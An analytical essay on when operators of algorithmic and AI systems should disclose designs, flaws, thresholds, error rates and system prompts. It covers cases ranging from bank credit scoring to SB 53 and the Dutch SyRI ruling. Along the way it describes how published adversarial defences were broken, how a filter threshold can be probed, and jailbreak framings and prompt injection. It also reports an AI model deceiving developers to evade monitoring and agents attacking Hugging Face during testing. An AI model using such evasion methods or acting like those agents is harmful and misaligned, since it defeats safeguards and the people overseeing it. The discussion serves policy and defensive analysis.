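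They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and they treat this small case as an indicator of a more general trade-off. The mathematics is sound, but their leader-follower game lets the defender announce only one fixed model, not a random choice such as leaving the model undefended 22 percent of the time. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that publishing the odds of a random choice differs from publishing its result, and that in two-player zero-sum games, a defender who publishes the best odds does as well as in the simultaneous game. On ImageNet, the defender could therefore publish the 22 percent probability and still hold the attacker to 36.07. Security falls in these games because the defender must commit to one model that the attacker knows about.

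Fenaux and colleagues expect that mixing defences with different weaknesses would help much more than mixing a defended model with an undefended one. The coin toss between A and B shows why this is plausible, but they did not test it, and all their experiments used images. Their results are good evidence that attackers can exploit even one small fact about a defence, but weak evidence for keeping a defence's existence secret, since the measured loss is tiny and a public policy of randomising would avoid it. The matching effect matters more for testing, because earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes and so underestimated, by a factor of almost four, the damage that the best attack does to defended CIFAR-10 models.

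### How published defences fare

An operator that hides its defence also loses the chance to learn that the defence doesn't work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine papers argued that their methods could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

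Seven of the nine defences shared a weakness. They interfered with the calculation an attacker uses to decide how to alter each pixel, which made the model's errors harder to find but no less likely. Athalye and colleagues found better ways to do the calculation and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The two defences that held up both used forms of adversarial training, and the stronger one still classified 47 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

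One of the failed defences resized each picture at random and added a random border, and its inventors considered it computationally "impossible" to attack the full range of possibilities. Athalye and colleagues knew the range but not the draw, just like the forger facing the bank's coin. They found alterations that worked for almost any draw, and the model's accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero. The equivalent in the bank's game would be a third way to prepare the payslip that succeeds 60 percent of the time against both A and B, which would make the coin useless. Randomising helps only if the defences fail to different attacks, and a defender is unlikely to be sure of this until capable people have tried to beat them all at once.

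Another defence appeared to raise accuracy under attack to 80 percent when its inventors combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30 percent, lower than with adversarial training alone. A bank that had secretly adopted the combination would have weakened its own payslip checker and might have discovered this only after losing money.

This is strong evidence that inventors are poor judges of their own defences, even when they try to attack them. It is weaker evidence about whether an operator should publish a defence it already uses, because nobody tried the same attacks without access to the papers. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one of the defences they broke may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know its exact process. Later studies, including Räber and colleagues' and *GateDrain* (2026), have repeatedly found that defences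 that seem to stop attackers who are unaware of them fail partly or completely against informed attackers.

The bank could get some of the benefit of publication without telling the public everything, by hiring testers, giving them the full design and asking them to break it. It would get fewer testers than if it published the design, and its customers would have to trust its account of the result. Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to make specific, testable claims that state how often the model is right, how large the alterations may be and what the attacker knows. A bank could publish such a claim without publishing the defence, and an outside tester with access could check it.

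### Reporting a flaw before anyone has fixed it

Disclosing how a system is designed is different from disclosing an unfixed flaw in it. For example, the fact that a payslip checker compresses every image is part of its design, whereas publishing an altered payslip that it accepts reveals a flaw that forgers can use immediately. Much of the fear of openness concerns flaws of this kind, while much of the argument for it concerns designs, so an operator should not be able to refuse to describe its safeguards merely because publishing a working attack would be dangerous.

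The software industry developed coordinated disclosure for flaws, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, say that AI has no comparable structured process and propose one that covers more than security. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that flaws which affect several models, as many jailbreaks do, are riskier to report before a fix exists. It also notes that the companies that need to know are hard to list, because many products contain AI models without the public's knowledge.

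Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit AI evaluator last updated in August 2026, divides flaws into two classes and treats them differently.

| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A reproducible weakness that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious people could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a feasible technical fix | Most other problems with how a model behaves |
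| Examples | Traditional software holes; jailbreaks that work on almost any request | Flattery, manipulation, hate speech, harm to users' mental health |
| Who hears first | Generally the developer | Transluce decides case by case |
| When the public hears | Generally within 60 days of the developer, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it | Possibly at once |

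The difference makes sense because different people would use the information in each case. If a chatbot encourages depressed users to stop taking their medicine, criminals gain little from knowing this, while users and their families can switch to another product. Keeping quiet for 60 days would protect the developer's reputation but leave users at risk. By contrast, the details of a jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks are very useful to attackers and of little use to the public. For behavioural flaws, Transluce therefore considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would help or harm the public.

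The boundary between the classes is less clear than the definitions suggest. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it also requires a vulnerability to have a specific and feasible fix, and developers can often block one version of a jailbreak without removing the underlying weakness. Advance notice is still useful because it lets the developer block the known version before it spreads. Transluce says it may also warn other developers whose systems could be affected, but it should normally do so.

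The policy also has exceptions. Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as details needed to make biological weapons, especially if the flaw is in a model whose weights are already public, since nobody can patch every copy. It may withhold some of its test inputs so it can later check whether a developer has fixed the whole problem or only the examples in the report. Developers that retaliate against researchers may get no advance notice. When Transluce has privileged access to a system, a confidentiality agreement can override the policy, though Transluce promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

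Developers' own rules can be stricter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers only security vulnerabilities and asks researchers to keep their findings confidential until both sides agree on disclosure. If such a rule has no deadline, a developer can delay publication by withholding its agreement.

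## Describing how a system was built and tested

A process description is an account of how an organisation built, tested and governs a system, including its policy on reporting flaws. Developers of large language models publish two main kinds, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies one model or product and reports its abilities, limits and test results. A safety framework covers all of a developer's models and sets out in advance how the developer will judge and respond to their risks.

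*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes several system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers safety tests before and after release, some by outside evaluators. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Anthropic's compliance framework explains how the company assesses threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The bank could cover the same topics in two pages, including what happens when a complaint exposes an error.

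### Which items carry a risk

| Item | Gaming | Copying | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Very little | Some, because a rival learns which data are worth getting | Some, if an attacker can plant material in a named source |
| Training method | Very little | The most of any item | Little |
| Tests and results | Very little | Little, because scores show how good a model is but not how to build it | Little for overall results, much for the exact prompts that broke the model |
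| Safeguards | Very little | Little | Depends on the detail |
| Responsible staff | None | None | Little if the bank gives job titles; names could help an impostor |
| Incident handling | None | None | Little, unless it describes an unfixed flaw |

Applicants can hardly use these items to game the system, because none of them shows which facts raise a score. A borrower who learns that the bank trained its model on loans from 2015 to 2022, and that a risk committee approved it, still doesn't know what income to claim. But a document's title doesn't reliably show what the document reveals. Meta has published 22 "system cards" that explain, among other things, which signals rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. That is a functional description, and people can use it to try to make their posts rank higher.

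Training methods are the most valuable item to competitors. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the open-source software company Red Hat, argue, however, that the basic blueprint of a model is available to everyone and that the value now lies in refinement, application and trust. This is fair for a broad outline of how a model is trained, but less so for the detailed method. Epoch AI found that some developers use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that knowing which experiments worked could save a rival a great deal of money.

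### Open design, closed exploit details

*Blueprints of Trust* proposes a rule for what a system card should contain. Developers would publish the design, the evaluation methods, the governance and the general hazards, but share "precise exploit paths and defense triggers" only through trusted channels. Sidhpurwala and colleagues base the rule on the history of open-source software, which is an imperfect guide to AI. But the rule can be justified without the analogy, because it withholds from the public exactly the details that attackers could use immediately.

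It is harder to decide who should see a filter's threshold. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list filter thresholds among the details to restrict. But they also propose software that would fill in the card automatically from a system's settings, including thresholds, which they count as useful evidence for auditors. They suggest generating an internal and a public version of each card, which would remove the conflict if the thresholds appeared only in the internal version.

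Whether a threshold needs to be kept secret depends on what an attacker can measure. Suppose a chatbot's filter scores every request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks and blocks anything above 0.8. A user who sees only that her request was blocked gains almost nothing from knowing the threshold, since she can't tell whether she scored 0.81 or 0.99. An attacker with a copy of the filter can reword a request until the copy scores it 0.79, then submit it once. If the developer hides the threshold, she can still find it to within 0.01 by submitting seven requests whose scores she knows from her copy, halving the possible range each time. Those extra requests give the developer a small chance to notice her.

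A bank that flags every transfer above €10,000 has a much better reason to keep its threshold secret than the chatbot developer does. Everyone can measure the amount of a transfer, so anyone who reads the threshold can avoid the flag by sending €9,999.

The public does not need to know the threshold in either case, because the error rates are enough. If the chatbot's developer raises the threshold to 0.9 to reduce complaints, and the filter then catches 85 percent of dangerous test requests instead of 95 percent, publishing both percentages shows the change without revealing either threshold.

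The rule is also hard to apply to past incidents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues imagine a health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens the filter, adds an instruction to the chatbot and publishes a new version of the card with a one-line description of the trick. Sidhpurwala and colleagues treat this as ordinary openness, but one line is enough for a reader to try the trick. The description is safe to publish if the fix also works on variants, such as questions about athletes' diets, so the developer should test those first.

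### What California requires and lets developers withhold

From January 2026, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires some AI developers to disclose some information about how they built and tested their systems. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

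| Recipient | What a large developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The public | A safety framework, which the developer reviews every year, and any material change to it, with reasons, within 30 days |
| The public, with each new model | Intended uses, restrictions, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months |
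| The same office | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes control, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer can therefore comply without disclosing anything about racial bias or bad medical advice. The act also does not require developers to describe their training methods, although a separate California law requires documentation of training data. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public documents and made them confidential.

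Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original text for five years. A developer that removed a filter's threshold could write, "We have removed one numerical setting because it would help people evade the filter." Readers would then know that something is missing and could judge the stated reason. The evaluator METR did something similar in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence.

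This rule is sensible, but although the act requires a redaction to be necessary, the developer decides whether it is, and nobody has to approve that decision. Trade secrecy is the most concerning ground for redaction, because a company could stretch it to cover an embarrassing test result that no rival could use.

The incident rule also has a gap. Most incidents the act defines as critical involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke out of a test and hacked another company without injuring anyone might not count as critical.

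*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is cautiously favourable about California's SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies are trusted to choose their own safety practices and government must verify what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. However, large parts of the verification still need work. The report says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it leaves open how detailed a framework should be.

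### What the European Union asks for

The EU's rules cover more of how developers train models, but much of the information goes to officials and business customers. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) record a model's architecture, training process, data and computing power on a standard form. The EU's AI Office can request this information, and firms that build products on the model can get the parts they need. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information. The Code also commits them to describing how they intend a model to behave, according to GovAI, a research group that republished *Trust but Verify* (2026).

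Signatories whose models pose systemic risks also write a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce those risks, but may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The EU's AI Act itself requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's template, the provider names the main public datasets and lists the top 10 percent of scraped web domains, measured by how much content it took from each. Smaller firms can list fewer domains. A newspaper can use this list to see whether a provider relied heavily on its site. A rival can learn where the text came from, but not how the provider cleaned it or in what proportions it mixed the sources, which is probably more valuable to know.

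### From the GPT-4 report to the loss record

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) gave test scores and described risks and safeguards, but withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" but did not say which reason applied to which item, so readers could not judge either reason. SB 53 would have changed little, because a developer need not justify omitting information that the act does not require it to disclose.

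Other developers have grown more secretive as well. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about subjects such as training data and computing power. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies, so the fall does not reflect only a change in behaviour.

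In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which developers normally keep private, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.8 means a loss of 0.22. The average loss over a long text measures how well the model predicts.

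The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability its models typically assigned to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

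Outsiders could also dispute what the figures meant. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If that is right, much of the acceleration was catching up, and the new pace may not last.

Pachocki accepted that the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The decision seems right, because a rival learns how fast OpenAI is improving, which may motivate it, but nothing about how to match that progress. The disclosure also prompted Kaplan (2026) to publish Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development because, for example, it leaves out what models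 learn in the later stage of reinforcement learning.

The GPT-4 report and the loss record both describe process. Outsiders could learn more about the pace of progress from the single loss curve than from pages of general assurance. But they have to take the curve on trust, because OpenAI drew the test text from its own codebase and they cannot repeat the measurement.

### Reassurance without a check

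The main weakness of process descriptions is that readers cannot verify them. A reader can see that a bank says it tests for sex discrimination every quarter, but not whether the tests took place or were any good. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection to the California law, which has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A polished document could therefore lead readers to trust a developer whose testing was poor or never happened.

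Defenders of SB 53 reply that a published commitment gives outsiders something to enforce. Brookings points to the law's annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports, and to a standard of risk that regulators and courts can evaluate. The law also prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and protects employees who report violations.

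Outsiders can use system cards to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, though the developer may dispute what they find. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then found no such tiers in the system cards for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control.

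The watchdog found this by comparing two public documents and needed no special access. But this method can't show whether a published risk tier is correct. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had committed to specific tiers, and a vaguer framework would have been harder to violate.

Public assurances can also have legal consequences outside SB 53. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. No court has ruled on this allegation yet. The suit supports the view that public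 statements can be enforced, but it came after the attack. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Three days after the suit, the state proposed relying less on companies' promises. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. With state standards, companies would no longer benefit from making vague promises, and independent testers could check the results that a system card only reports. The testers would need far more access than any process description gives.

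## Describing what a system does and which factors it uses

An independent tester first needs to know what a system is for and which factors it bases its decisions on. A functional description provides this information, and an operator can publish only some parts of the description.

| Part | What the bank might publish | What it gives an applicant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The score predicts whether a borrower will default within two years | Nothing |
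| Kinds of input | Credit records, income, existing debts | Very little, since the form already asks about most of them |
| Error profile | How often the bank wrongly refuses and wrongly approves people in each group | Nothing |
| List of factors | Missed payments, card balance, monthly income | A direction, such as lowering her card balance |
| Weights | Points for each factor | The cheapest way to gain points |
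| Exact cut-offs | The bank lends from 600 points | How far to go before she can stop |

A bank alone decides what its credit score predicts and which records it learns from, so applicants can't game either choice. Some of the weights are also harmless to disclose, because applicants can't change the facts those weights apply to. For example, the bank could publish the points for a payment missed last year and withhold the points for this month's card balance.

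Cofone and Strandburg also propose that operators state what a system is suitable for. A hiring tool may work well for candidates with conventional careers and badly for others. A rejected candidate who knows this has a reason to ask that a person read her application.

### What an error profile reveals

Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive if it benefits the person judged, and false if it is mistaken from society's point of view. A false positive is then an undeserved loan, and a false negative is an undeserved refusal. (People who build fraud detectors usually call a flag the positive result, which reverses the labels.) Here is an invented error profile for the bank:

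| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Wrongly refused (false negatives) | 20, or 2.5% | 80, or 10% |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly approved (false positives) | 80, or 40% | 20, or 10% |
| All errors | 100, or 10% | 100, or 10% |

The bank refuses good borrowers in Group B four times as often as in Group A, where most of its mistakes are approving loans it should have refused. If it published only its overall error rate, it would seem to treat the groups equally. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same pattern in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants.

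The bank can't fill in this table from its ordinary records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate the missing figures by closely reviewing a sample of refusals, or by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. Cofone and Strandburg consider it a warning sign if an operator fails to produce any estimate. They would then look at outcomes, which need no estimate. Here the bank approves 860 people in Group A and 740 in Group B. Such a gap justifies questions but doesn't prove error, since real groups may differ in how many of their members would repay.

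Cofone and Strandburg claim that publishing an error profile raises no legitimate concern about gaming or trade secrecy, and that courts should reject arguments to the contrary. This is largely right. A woman in Group B who reads the table learns that the bank serves people like her badly, but not what to write on her form. They also cite a finding about PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. Between 99.4 and 99.9 percent of its predictions were wrong, depending on the type of crime. That figure is strong evidence against the program, but a burglar can't use it to work out which streets the police will patrol.

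Publishing error rates can help people evade a system if the operator breaks them down by method of evasion instead of by group of people. Suppose a benefits office reports that it catches 90 percent of false claims above €5,000 and 10 percent of those below €500. Fraudsters would know to keep their claims small. A very low overall catch rate might also tempt people who had assumed they would get caught. An operator can avoid the first problem by publishing error rates by group and giving the breakdown by method only to its supervisor. The second is harder to avoid, but the public should probably know if an office catches almost nobody.

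### How much more to disclose

Cofone and Strandburg use the error profile to decide what else an operator should reveal. Their rule depends on how accurate the proxy is.

Full disclosure would normally be acceptable if a proxy makes few mistakes of either kind, unless a commercial developer still has to recover its investment. Such a proxy is usually hard to satisfy without having the quality it stands for. For example, a software company could check course grades instead of magazine subscriptions.

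Even an accurate proxy can be gamed. Suppose only members of a gang use a hideout, so the police can identify members by watching the door. The method is nearly perfect until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg would allow secrecy here, but they would require the operator to explain why the link between the proxy and gang membership is so fragile, and why it can't find an equally accurate proxy that would still work after disclosure.

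Proxies of middling quality are the hardest case because they make errors that cheats can exploit and that honest people may want to correct. Cofone and Strandburg concede that sometimes "a secret, gameable proxy is the social optimum", because a fair, accurate alternative that nobody could game would cost too much. Even then, they would publish whatever people can't exploit and show the rest to an oversight body.

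The balance of a system's errors helps show whether its operator sincerely fears gaming. A lender that already approves many people who default can't care very much about undeserved loans, so its warnings about gaming deserve more suspicion than those of a lender that approves few.

The rule has no numerical boundaries. Cofone and Strandburg leave experts and the political process to decide how many errors make a proxy good or poor in each setting. Operators will therefore have a strong incentive to describe their systems as using proxies that are neither good nor poor, because secrecy is easiest to defend in those cases.

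Cofone and Strandburg hold that disclosure is almost always desirable when a system uses poor proxies. They accept that a rough method can be reasonable, for instance as an initial screen before a careful review, but they don't think gaming is a good reason to hide it. They argue that a poor proxy leads to so many wrongful refusals that people who learn to satisfy it may well be correcting its mistakes.

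Whether disclosing a lender's criteria mostly helps people who deserve loans depends on how many applicants would repay. Suppose the lender misjudges 40 percent of good borrowers and 40 percent of bad ones. If 800 of its 1,000 applicants would repay, it refuses 320 good borrowers and 120 bad ones, so most people who learn to pass would deserve their loans. If only 500 would repay, it refuses 200 good borrowers and 300 bad ones, so most people who learn to pass would not deserve them. Bad borrowers may also try harder to learn how to pass.

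Publishing the criteria for a fraud check could make it much less effective. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent, and a poor check flags 30 of the fraudulent claims and 380 honest ones. If the office published its criteria, 25 of the 30 fraudsters might change their claims to avoid the flag, while honest claimants, who don't expect trouble, would change nothing. The office would then investigate 385 people to catch five fraudsters, instead of 410 to catch 30.

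Gaming can ruin a poor proxy, but the office would lose little, because the proxy was of little use anyway. If the office picked 410 claims at random, it would catch about 20 fraudsters, only ten fewer than the secret check caught, and it could tell everyone how it picked the claims. Cofone and Strandburg's conclusion therefore holds up better than their reason for it. The exception would be a search for something so dangerous, such as bombs in luggage, that even a small improvement on chance is worth having.

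### Showing the criteria only to regulators

Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, is much more worried about gaming. In June 2026, in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, he distinguished two policies. Audit transparency gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes. Operational transparency shows the decision criteria to the people whom the system judges. Talbert would have regulators choose audit transparency when three conditions hold:

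1. The people judged have strong incentives to optimise against the system.
2. They have the technical capacity to infer how inputs affect decisions.
3. There is a gap between what the system measures and the outcome it is meant to achieve.

He thinks credit scoring and search ranking meet all three, and points to the industries that help clients raise a score or ranking without improving anything else.

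These conditions are easier to meet than Cofone and Strandburg's four prerequisites for gaming, because they don't require that people be able to change the facts that count. The second condition also partly weakens the argument, since hiding the criteria protects less if people can already infer how inputs affect decisions. Both of the industries he mentions developed while lenders and search engines kept their exact formulas secret, so although they are good evidence that people game scores, they are poor evidence that publication would make this much worse. His observation that people can adapt faster than an institution can revise its algorithm is more persuasive, especially for a score as slow to replace as SCHUFA's.

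Talbert thinks people should know that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and that they should have a real way to challenge the result. He concedes that a challenge is harder without the details. If a bank refuses someone a loan and tells her only that it considered "income and credit history", she can't tell whether it misread her salary or applied a bad rule to the right figure. She might be able to tell if the bank gave reasons for her own refusal, even if it published no general criteria.

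Regulators may also fail to act on what they see. Talbert replies that publishing the criteria would only shift enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the outcome. He would instead strengthen regulators with independent auditors, compulsory reports of bad outcomes and stronger rights to challenge decisions. His plan is sensible, but he assumes that a government that neglects its existing powers will use new ones. A right to challenge decisions is also of little use to people who can't see what to challenge, unless an auditor or a court can examine the criteria for them.

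Talbert would have operators report significant disparities between groups to regulators but not to the public. Cofone and Strandburg have the better argument on this point. Talbert's conditions concern decision criteria, and an error rate for Group B is not a criterion that anyone can satisfy. Also, if the public never sees a disparity, it can't notice that the regulator has ignored it.

### SyRI and the fear that people would adapt

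The Dutch government ran SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system with neither public criteria nor strong independent oversight. It combined files from benefit offices, the tax authority, municipalities and others to look for fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data. SyRI gave points for each risk indicator it found, more for rarer ones, and a total above a cut-off produced a potential hit. After an analyst reviewed the hit, the labour inspectorate could file a risk report, and nobody had to tell the person concerned. The report could stay on a register for two years.

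Civil society groups sued. The State refused to disclose the indicators or the model, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct if it did. It also gave the judges no verifiable information for assessing its description of the system.

The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a compelling purpose and that the government could use risk profiles. It nevertheless ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The secrecy mattered in several ways:

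- The court couldn't check the State's claims that SyRI used a simple decision tree and that the inspectorate had validated it.
- People couldn't defend themselves against a risk report.
- The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was drawing links from low income or an immigrant background.

The analysts' review did not solve this problem, because how they made the final selection was secret too. The court also based its ruling on the large quantity of data and the lack of an independent review before each project.

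The court found that the State's reason could not justify so much secrecy with so few safeguards, but it did not decide whether publication would have helped fraudsters. It objected to the lack of insight "without further legal safeguards to compensate", so a government could perhaps keep its cut-off secret if independent experts examined the whole model, which is close to what Talbert proposes.

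The State's case is stronger for some parts of the description than for others. One of its examples of a suspicious pattern was a person who received social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. Publishing that indicator would warn cheats to make their claims consistent, but it would also help honest people who had filled in the wrong form. Another example was a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year, which a cheat could avoid by keeping the money elsewhere. The State's fear that people would adapt was therefore plausible for some indicators, but it didn't justify withholding the validation results, because a claimant wouldn't learn how to avoid detection from SyRI's error rate.

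The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that Dutch authorities soon announced reviews of their own fraud systems.

### System prompts and behaviour specifications

A chatbot has no short list of weighted factors that its developer could publish. The nearest equivalents are a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and a behaviour specification, which is a longer account of how the developer wants its models to behave.

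*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and that some tell their models to refuse to reveal them. It lists possible reasons, including protecting proprietary methods, stopping users from finding ways around safety rules, and preventing prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. Most of the 109 users surveyed for the paper wanted more transparency.

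Anthropic is an exception because it began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). In September 2026 he compared the prompts for two successive models in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and found a long new rule against reproducing lyrics. Anthropic had added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. According to an automated summary in his archive, Anthropic had also dropped rules that told Claude not to thank users for reaching out or invite them to keep talking. Publishing the prompts therefore lets people who worry about emotional dependence on chatbots ask about a specific change.

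The lyrics rule also shows how a developer can publish a rule without making it easy to game. Under it, Claude may quote songs and poems first published before 1929, but must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word. A user who reads the rule therefore gains little by claiming a recent song is a century old. The bank protects itself in a similar way by checking payslips.

Willison points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, and that its chat apps also use unpublished instructions for particular tools and features. Some of these instructions might help someone write a convincing prompt injection. But they also appear to include the rules on when Claude may end an abusive conversation, which Willison learned about by asking the model. It is hard to see how those rules would help an attacker.

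Published prompts can also help outsiders hold a developer to account after something goes wrong. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and hateful posts. Neumann and colleagues traced xAI's response through its public record of prompt changes. Without that record, the public would have had only the company's account of its repairs. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar permission, and on 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

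Very little public evidence shows that publishing a prompt or specification has helped anyone misuse a model. Anthropic has kept publishing for two years, which suggests that it hasn't seen serious harm, though a company might not report such harm if it did. Leaks make the effect difficult to measure. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted prompts from deployed models, and Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) relies on a copy from a public collection of leaked prompts. Because a determined attacker can often get the text anyway, official publication mainly informs other people.

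*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) finds that openness can help attackers, but it examines the release of weights, training data and training code. An attacker who has the weights can remove a model's safety training, while one who has only read the system prompt still has to get past that training and any filters the developer runs.

OpenAI publishes a behaviour specification, the Model Spec, which separates hard rules from defaults. Users and businesses building on the model can change the defaults but not the hard rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The Spec leaves out the training recipe and many finer distinctions in internal policy. It also describes only the model, not the rest of the product, which includes monitoring and other safeguards.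 This is roughly like a bank publishing its lending policy but not its fraud triggers.

A specification also lets people measure errors. Measuring how often a chatbot wrongly refuses requests requires a standard for which requests it should accept. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and in March 2026 it released test scenarios with results for each section. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it had already put an earlier version in the public domain and published test prompts with it. Outsiders with ordinary access to a model can run such tests themselves, but they can't check OpenAI's record of pretraining loss this way.

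A developer can game public tests by training its model on the published scenarios, which can raise the model's score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Outside testers therefore need some scenarios of their own that the developer hasn't seen.

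## Explaining individual outputs

A published list of factors applies to everyone, so an applicant who reads it still doesn't know why the bank refused her. She needs an explanation of her own case. The bank can list the inputs that most affected the decision, or describe a change that would have altered the result, which researchers call a counterfactual. A language model can also supply the reasoning it writes before it answers.

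| Explanation | Example | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that mattered most | "Two missed payments cost you 60 points" | Check whether she really missed them, and dispute the entry if not |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved you with a card balance below €1,000" | Decide whether to make the change, and complain if the bank refuses her again afterwards |
| Written reasoning | A chatbot's working on a tax question | Find the step where it went wrong, such as using last year's allowance |

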